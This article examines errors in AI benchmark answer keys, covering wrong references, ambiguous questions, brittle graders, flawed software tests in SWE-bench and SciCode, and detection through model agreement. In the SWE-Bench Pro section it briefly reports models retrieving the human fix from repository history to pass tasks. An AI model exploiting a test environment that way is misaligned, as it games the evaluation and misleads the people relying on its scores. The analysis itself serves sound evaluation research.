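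[(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)] / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)],

and for the first observer it is 1 because all the angles are equal. The second observer must therefore find a ratio of (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°), which works out to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The reference answer was −√2. The author had the right algebra and slipped in the last line of arithmetic. No reviewer needed relativity to spot this, because 1 − cos θ is never negative and so the ratio can't be negative either.

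Most mistakes are harder to see. Zhai and colleagues describe a mathematics question whose reference answer was a plausible general formula. They found that the formula was wrong only when they worked out small cases. In every subject, most of the defective answers in the questions they revised were simply incorrect, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

A missing assumption can leave a question with several correct answers. CritPt's challenge 44 is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting quantum spins on a hexagonal grid. The challenge sets all interaction strengths to 1 and asks, among other things, for the lowest possible energy to three decimal places. Physicists write such spins either with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two spins together, so spin operators give an energy a quarter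 as large. The question didn't specify which to use, so two physicists could both solve it correctly and submit different energies. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the full energy formula.

Sometimes a question leaves out data needed to answer it, rather than a convention. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance, speed or timing. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol responded that the question didn't give enough information to determine the answer, and was marked wrong.

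An ambiguously worded question contains enough information but can be read in two ways. One question in UGPhysics is about a mass on a spring with friction. At a level of friction called critical damping, the mass returns to rest as fast as possible without overshooting. The question asks whether the mass could ever "return to the equilibrium position more quickly" with less friction than this. The key's answer is no, which is correct if returning means settling there. But with less friction the mass can reach that position sooner and then swing past it, so yes is also correct.

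A correction can also depend on how the question is read. One computer science question that Zhai and colleagues revised is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. Both answers seem defensible, since an engineer who ran the test might well see a rate just below 1.

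Answer keys can also go out of date if nobody revises them. Zhai and colleagues have a separate category for questions that accepted theory has overturned. It was not the leading defect in any of the five subjects they revised, so this cause appears less common than plain mistakes and unclear wording. It could become more common as a benchmark ages, particularly in biology and medicine, where new studies often change the accepted answer.

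Brittle matching, where the grader rejects a correct answer because it is written differently, is the only cause that doesn't involve an error in the key. The grader that rejected the correct rope tension in PHYBench measures how many edits would turn one expression into another. In PRISM-Physics, grader errors accounted for 48 of 74 apparent failures. In one problem, about a diver slowing down in water, the model's results matched the key in all four parts, but the model had written bx/m instead of (b/m)x and used a different notation for the acceleration.

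Using a language model as the grader reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One HLE-Physics question asked for the force between the ends of a stretched polymer when the ends are close together. GPT-5.6-Sol gave a more general formula and then its simplified form for small distances. The grader marked the answer wrong, although the simplified form matched the key except for a minus sign showing that the force was attractive.

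These causes also affect easy benchmarks. The hardest ones differ in using adversarial filtering, and Ríos attributes the high error rate in *Humanity's Last Exam* to it. A question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to pass the filter, because a model that solves it correctly appears to fail. If 3% of the exam's 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong reference answer, and no model happened to give the same wrong answer, all 2,100 would have passed. They would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the human reviewers.

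## What do wrong answers in the key do to a score?

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's questions have a key error, and that the grader makes no mistakes of its own. On the sound questions, which are a share 1 − e of the total, the model answers correctly with probability a. On the others it earns credit only if its answer matches the wrong one in the key, which happens with probability m. Its expected score is

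S = (1 − e)a + em.

A model's score S differs from its accuracy a on sound questions by S − a = e(m − a), where e is the share of reference answers that are wrong and m is the share of those wrong answers that the model reproduces. Key errors therefore lower the score of any model for which m is smaller than a. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. A model that is right on only 97% of the sound questions but reproduces every mistake in the key scores 97.2%, so the less accurate model gets the higher score. In practice, a perfect model's score is only about 1 − e, because some key errors are ambiguous questions and the model may choose the reading that the question's author had in mind.

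Estimates of m are rare, but a few can be worked out from published corrections. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a test in which a model picks the dictionary meaning of a word in a given sentence. After reviewers changed 211 reference answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 of them, so it had matched at most 21 of the old answers, or 10%. Models helped choose which answers people reviewed, so this figure is probably too low. On the *Humanity's Last Exam* questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, GPT-5.2 had scored 14.4% against the original answers. A model that saw the answer key in training, or that shares a misconception with the people who wrote it, would probably have a higher m.

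### What a failure means near the top

The share of marked failures that comes from key errors is e(1 − m)/(1 − S). The table shows how this share changes as a model improves, with e = 5% and m = 0.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Failures caused by the model (% of all questions) | Failures caused by the key (% of all questions) | Key errors as a share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
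| 60% | 57.0% | 38.0% | 5.0% | 12% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 84% |

Between the last two rows, the model's own errors fall by four fifths, but its score rises by less than four points. Reading through the first model's failures would mostly reveal its weaknesses, while reading through the last model's would mostly reveal mistakes in the key.

Faulty questions and answers explain many, but not all, of the remaining failures on older benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen such benchmarks and read every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the failures. The rest were real mistakes by the models, some of them on very easy questions. In one question,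 somebody stirs coffee with a pen, "it" gets full of ink, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested got this wrong.

In four of the benchmarks, including the school-level word problems of GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions was larger than the share the leading models reportedly got wrong. If the samples were representative, the models must have matched the key on some faulty questions, so m was above zero. The true number of faults is probably higher than the number found, because nobody read the questions on which every model agreed with the key.

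### Filtering for difficulty also collects mistakes

Adversarial filtering builds a benchmark from the questions a model fails, so the same formula gives the share of those questions that have a wrong reference answer. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the filter model solves 80% of the 950 sound ones. It fails 190 sound questions and, if m = 0, all 50 of the others. Of the 240 questions that pass the filter, 21% have a wrong reference answer. If the filter model solves 90% of the sound questions instead, only 95 of those remain and the share rises to 34%, even though the writers made no more mistakes. If they also have to write harder questions to beat the better model, they may make more mistakes, which would raise the share further.

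In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often the images that classifiers get wrong are mislabelled. The study used ImageNet, where most of the wrong labels are known because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among images that a single standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a larger panel got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a filter for hard images is meant to find.

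Guo's figures also show that m = 0 is too pessimistic for a large panel. They imply that only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest filter, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label for each of the others. Wrong labels still made up a larger share of the remaining images, since the filter removed over 98% of the correctly labelled ones. Classifiers can match a wrong ImageNet label by accident fairly easily because ImageNet has a fixed list of 1,000 classes. A wrong formula in a mathematics benchmark is much harder to match by accident, so more of the errors would probably survive there.

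People can remove errors after the filtering. For ImageNet-A, another filtered image benchmark, annotators selected clear pictures from the filtered set, and Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet itself. This is a loose estimate, because the person checking the sample found 30% of the images too unclear to judge. Cleaning doesn't necessarily make a benchmark easy. A separate group of models scored 22% on ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and 44% on the 444 of these images whose labels were confirmed by two independent relabellings.

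### Auditing only the failures

Expert time is expensive, so auditors often check only the questions that a model got wrong. Ansari and colleagues did this for HLE-Physics. After they dropped 86 of the 202 questions as defective, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Dropping failures raises a score whatever the reason for dropping them. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 marks. If the model had earned none of those marks on the 86 dropped questions, its score on the remaining 116 would be 82%. The reported figure is slightly lower, probably because the model earned a few marks on the dropped questions in the separate runs used for scoring. Dropping 86 failures at random would have raised the score just as much, so the corrected score is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions about which failures to blame on the key.

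If those decisions are right, the method works quite well. On a benchmark with e = 40%, m = 10% and a = 80%, the model scores 52%. Dropping every failure caused by a key error raises the score to 81%, close to the true 80%. The small excess comes from defective questions on which the model matched the wrong answer, which reviewers miss because they check only failures. But if the reviewers also drop half of the model's genuine errors, the score rises to 90%.

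Disagreements between reviewers give some idea of the uncertainty in the corrected HLE-Physics score. If the 13 dropped questions on which one reviewer blamed the model were counted as failures, the score would fall from 78.7% to about 71%, still far above 47.3%.

Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly. That is a good reason to leave such questions out, but it rests on the same reviewers' judgement and doesn't cover questions too ambiguous to have a correct answer. The other models' gains are also inconclusive. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to have earned marks on fewer than a tenth of the dropped questions, which could be because the keys were wrong or because the questions were very hard. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, where specialists reviewed every question, doesn't have this problem.

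Guo's results for ImageNet-Hard, a third filtered benchmark, show how much a score can depend on checking the answers already marked correct. When Guo accepted the correct labels in addition to the old ones, so that a model could only gain marks, the best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the correct labels, on a slightly smaller set of images, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it also lost 13% of its earlier successes. The difference should be smaller in physics, where a model is less likely to match a wrong answer by chance, but Ansari and colleagues did not check the 104 HLE-Physics questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched the key.

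### When rankings survive

Many users of benchmarks mainly want to know which model is better. For two models, the formula gives

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂).

If both models match wrong reference answers equally often, errors in the key shrink the gap between their scores but leave the better model ahead. The worse model scores higher only if its match rate on those wrong answers exceeds the better model's by more than (1 − e)/e times the true gap, where e is the share of reference answers that are wrong. With a true gap of 2 points and 5% of the key wrong, its match rate would have to be more than 38 points higher. With 48% wrong, a difference of just over 2 points is enough.

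*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) analyses questions with two possible answers. If each label is correct with probability q and label errors are independent of the models' errors, the expected gap between two models' measured accuracies shrinks from ε to (2q − 1)ε. With labels that are 90% correct, a 2-point lead becomes 1.6 points. A smaller gap takes more questions to detect, but Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough labelling budget, it is better to collect one label each for many questions than several labels each for fewer questions. The main exception is when label errors systematically favour the worse model.

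Moritz Hardt makes a broader case for rankings in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but model rankings often do. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing science gets from benchmarks.

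Several later corrections fit this view. On ImageNet-Hard, accepting only the correct labels moved the ten best models by at most two places in the ranking. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that errors in translated questions lower all models' scores by similar amounts and barely change the models' ranking.

The clearest counterexample is BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether systems can turn plain-English questions into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 100 questions, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems. The systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and up to nine. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh.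 The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.85 between the uncorrected sample and the full public set, but only 0.32 between the uncorrected and corrected samples. Some of this movement may be due to chance because the sample was small, and some may be due to corrections to the questions rather than the answers.

Another cause was a systematic error by the annotators, who left the keyword DISTINCT out of several reference queries. Without it, a query meant to count different customers, for example, will count some of them twice. CHESS lost marks for including the keyword, while another system gained marks by making the same mistake as the annotators. This is the exception in Dorner and Hardt's theorem, and it occurred on a benchmark where nearly half of the sampled questions needed correction.

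A selective audit can also change how models rank. On UGPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 86.5% to 83.0%. After Ansari and colleagues removed 18 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and changed the grader, GPT-5.6-Sol led by 92.1% to 90.9%. The scores imply that Gemini had earned about 12 marks on those 18 questions. Gemini may have learned the key's wrong answers, since the questions come from public exercises, or some of those answers may have been right.

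A ranking can be wrong even if it replicates on a second test set. *SALUS* (2026) reports that closely matched systems keep their order from BIRD's public set to its hidden test set far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of annotation error, though the analysis may also have overestimated the noise in the public set.

Hardt doesn't expect the stability of the ImageNet era to carry over fully to language models. They train on large parts of the internet, so a worse model may outscore a better one because it has seen more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. In some popular benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones.

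Even a perfect answer key can leave the top places undecided. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) considers only the chance involved in which tasks a benchmark includes, and it puts 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A hospital also can't learn from a correct ranking whether the best model gets one answer in ten wrong or one in a hundred. It needs an accurate score for that, and a key with 5% errors can't provide one at that level of performance.

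## Do software tests give programming a better answer key?

Software tests let an evaluator run a model's code instead of comparing it with somebody's answer, but benchmarks that use them can still be faulty. HumanEval uses handwritten tests for short functions. Later benchmarks take tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to protect code in daily use. Two audits in 2026 found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks in one such benchmark and more than a quarter of those in another.

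### From bug report to benchmark task

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which also records every past change. When a user reports a problem (an issue), a developer proposes a change that fixes it (a pull request). A maintainer, who helps run the project, then decides whether to merge the change. The developer usually adds tests to the same pull request to catch the problem if it returns.

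The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these records into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the human fix or the tests. After the model has changed the code, the evaluator runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model earns credit only if every test passes.

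Tests still reflect what their author had in mind, even though nobody compares the model's code with the human fix. Suppose a library has a function that averages a list of numbers, and a user files an issue saying that it crashes on an empty list and should give a clear error message. The human fix gives the message "list is empty", and the test requires exactly those words. The test is too strict, because a model whose message is "cannot average an empty list" fails even though it has resolved the issue.

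Now suppose another issue asks the function to skip missing values, and the only test checks that it returns 3 for the list 2, missing, 4. A model's code instead fills the gap with the average of its neighbours. The test doesn't catch the error, because (2 + 3 + 4)/3 is also 3. A test with the list 2, missing, 4, 9 would catch it, because the code returns 4.5 and the correct result is 5.

Neither fault matters much in the original project, where the developer already has a fix and a maintainer reads it. A benchmark, however, uses the same test to grade solutions that the test's author never anticipated. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Developers rarely write tests with that aim. The tests also serve as both answer key and grader, which makes key errors hard to distinguish from grader errors.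 One could blame the first example on an overly strict grader or on an issue that left out the required wording.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew early on that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it with most major releases. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

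To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had various faults.

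One task is to make pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, take account of type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix happened to include a new function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import. If a solution has no function of that name, the test file can't load, however good the solution is. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

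The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which would contain most of the tests that are too weak. All 82 had passed the review by three engineers in 2024. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution other than the one shown, which is harder than confirming that the test and the human fix agree.

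OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a new parameter named `edit_only` in the web framework Django, though the description didn't clearly ask for it. The model recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per task. Each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

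Overly specific tests and memorized fixes make each other worse as problems. A model that works out its own solution fails a test that requires an arbitrary name, while one that has memorized the human fix uses that name and passes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from longer tasks and tried to avoid both problems. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code, and another 276 come from the private code of startups. According to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide from a company that sells tools for coding agents, annotators also rewrote the task descriptions and listed the required function names, so that a solution wouldn't fail over a name missing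 from the description.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks. An automated filter used the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

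OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a particular implementation, so working solutions fail |
| Underspecified description | The tests demand behaviour that the description omits and an engineer couldn't reasonably infer |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests |

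The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading task description. A task from the OpenLibrary project called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The agents and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests, which the agents reported in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Either figure could be too low, because the engineers did not look at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and a weak test is easy to overlook if every model appears to succeed.

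Models can also pass tasks that are judged broken. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it failed 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses about names may explain others. Some models also found the answer in the repository, because the test environment contained the project's full history, including the human fix. Morph cites a check in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June for this reason.

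OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it, and Scale AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in September. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) and kept 642. That share is about twice OpenAI's, but a final round of edits covered the whole set, so some of the repaired tasks may have had only minor faults. The repairs were difficult to get right. An automated audit flagged 387 tasks, engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed, and two further audits then flagged another 200. The team did not change any of the human fixes that serve as reference solutions. Those worked, and the faults were in the task descriptions and the tests.

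### Tests that check a number

Tests for scientific code need expected results, which somebody has to calculate first. The benchmark SciCode consists of research problems, mainly in the natural sciences, divided into steps. For each step, the model writes a function, and the tests compare the function's output with stored numbers from a reference program. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes.

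In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 SciCode test problems and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because its description didn't determine an answer. In the other 64, they counted 192 defects that caused correct solutions to fail and only eight tests that were too lenient. The 192 defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems, because one bad step is enough to fail a whole problem.

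Spotting 150 of the 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. In one case, a sign error in the reference formula for a rotation produced a matrix that couldn't represent a rotation. In another, the task was to write a matrix as a product of two others, Q and R. Flipping the sign of the last column of Q and of the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are correct, but the test accepted only one. Unstated conventions, like the choice of sign here, were the most common scientific defect.

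The test for a simulation of the helium atom had a different fault. The simulation uses random numbers, and the test depended on one particular sequence of them. Hu and colleagues replaced it with one that checks whether the average energy is close to helium's known lowest energy. A program can now pass with any sequence of random numbers if its physics is right.

They then ran twelve models on both versions. Accuracy on whole problems ranged from 9% to 27% on the original version and from 69% to 92% on the corrected one. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 23.4% to 92.2%, while ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. The team traced the gains of four models step by step, and each of the 164 newly passed steps corresponded to a documented correction.

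Most of these scores come from single runs, and every reviewer was a co-author of the paper. A fuller description might also make a problem easier, though Hu and colleagues maintain that the difficulty is unchanged. Their claim is convincing for a sign convention, which specifies which correct answer to give but not how to find it. It is less clearly convincing where the original problem left out part of the specification. The corrected problems are still demanding without the expert-written background that normally accompanies each step. When the researchers withheld it, GPT-5.5's score fell from 90.6% to 65.6%.

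### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers expect a change to do more than pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes written by models for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them.

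METR counts that 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would adjust the 34% to anywhere from 62% down to 42%. The gap before adjustment was 35 points, so the maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, whatever the exact adjustment.

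Some rejections concerned style or the project's coding standards. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't resolve the issue, and the tests had missed the problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

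METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one task. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular rejected solutions. A change that fails an unfair test can also be a poor one. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to occur.

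Even a maintainer's opinion is a forecast of how easy the code will be to work with later. *SlopCodeBench* tests that ease more directly by having agents extend their own earlier code as the requirements change, over 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. Poorly structured code should make the later changes harder, even if it passed the first tests.

### Tests written for the benchmark

Test writers can allow for unfamiliar solutions if they know their tests will be used to grade them. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 repositories. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't find them in the repository's history and is unlikely to have seen them in training. Datacurve also wrote each test program by hand to check what the software does, however the model implemented it.

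VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's finding that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while both rates were close to zero for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing its own benchmark with a rival, but its SWE-Bench Pro figures are in line with what OpenAI found two months later.

Writing tasks specifically for evaluation doesn't guarantee good tests. Contributors did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, but *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 of the tasks, roughly a third, needed repair. In 57% of those, the instructions and the tests didn't match. One test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Other tasks had time or memory limits that were too tight because contributors had based them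 on their own solutions.

Tests of behaviour can also miss security flaws. Suppose the task is to repair a login page, and the tests check that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't. A solution that also saves every password in a readable log file would pass.

### An existing program as the reference

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, doesn't need anyone to write down the correct results. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI explains that the model receives the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program any number of times. If the documentation doesn't specify whether the output has one space or two, the model can run the program and check.

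Evaluators then run both programs on hundreds or thousands of inputs and require identical output on every one. They keep about a third of the tests hidden, so a model can't pass by storing a table of known answers. They also score the new program on a separate system without the original, which prevents the model's code from calling it.

One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for date annotations, so the task remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule. Most of the programs are open source, and models have probably seen the original code in training. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they seemed to remember. Epoch AI concludes that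 memory doesn't dominate the results, though it may contribute.

This design treats the original program as correct even where it has a bug, so a faithful copy must reproduce the bug. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone could read or maintain the new code. Two programs can also give the same output on every test but differ on a malicious input that nobody tried, so matching output is weak evidence of security.

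MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually precise. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, said on an Epoch AI podcast that models can keep working on such tasks for a long time partly because they can tell how much progress they have made. An ordinary issue, such as a request for "a clear error message", leaves the developer to decide what counts as clear, and MirrorCode doesn't measure how well models make such decisions.

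## Can models find the errors in a human answer key?

Having experts redo every question in a benchmark is slow and expensive, while models can answer all of them cheaply. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) paid about $61 to run twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions. Evaluators can therefore use models to choose which questions an expert should check. The basic method is to run several strong models and send the expert only the questions where all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also started from automated flags that people then checked.

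### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions with four options each, and 500 of the reference answers are wrong. Three models each answer 90% of the questions correctly and otherwise pick one of the wrong options at random. If their errors are independent, all three give the correct answer with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so they unanimously contradict about 365 of the 500 wrong reference answers. On a question with a correct reference answer, all three make the same mistake with probability 3 × (0.1/3)³, or about 1 in 9,000, so they unanimously contradict roughly one of the 9,500 correct reference answers.

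Now suppose the three models are copies of one model and always give the same answer. Each is still right 90% of the time, but all three are wrong the other 10%.

| | Wrong reference answers flagged | Correct reference answers flagged | Key errors as a share of flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 365 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Identical errors | 483 | 950 | 34% |

If three models make errors independently, a unanimous vote against the answer key nearly proves that the key is wrong. But if they all make the same errors, their vote is no better evidence than one model's, and the key is wrong in only about a third of such cases. Real models share some of their errors, so the chance that the key is wrong lies between these two cases.

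### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and more accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

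These figures probably overstate the problem, because any answer that differed from MMLU's key counted as wrong. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, they appear to share a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of better models, which could explain part of the similarity between accurate models.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using texts that their publishers later corrected. The researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts, and asked five models to answer them without any documents. The models often gave neither version, but when they gave one, it was the erroneous version in 57 of 127 answers. All five gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three, so a third of their unanimous choices were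 wrong. On one of those three, about an EU regulation on plastics that touch food, all five models said that a certain test was not mandatory. The regulation originally said this, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. These results are close to a worst case, because every question was about a mistake that had already been published.

The effect of shared errors can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are worth

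k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.51. The models in these studies acted as judges instead of taking exams, so the numbers may not carry over exactly.

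Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a larger Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

### Twelve models and MMLU

Despite these shared errors, the basic method worked well on MMLU. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key for 69 questions. Reviewers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the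 other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other.

One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

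At least 91% of the flags were therefore errors in the answer key. This is probably partly because the leading models now make few mistakes on MMLU, so there are few sound questions that all twelve could get wrong. Many of MMLU's errors are also slips that a competent solver would not reproduce. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) mentions cases where the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU's key has C.

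Unanimous disagreement missed most of the known errors, though. In MMLU-Redux, experts had already corrected 85 of the reference answers that Yue and Vance compared, and all twelve models disagreed with the original answer in only 34 of those 85 cases. Unanimity is a strict requirement. Even if each model independently gave the correct answer to 93% of the questions with a wrong key, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them. Accepting a large majority instead would catch more errors but produce more false alarms.

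Agreement between models is less reliable evidence of an error in the key when the models are weaker. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied the method to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), all usable answers from three models matched each other but differed from the key, compared with 1.3% on MMLU. When two of the three models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance. The researchers therefore call the 134 questions candidates for review and don't count them as errors.

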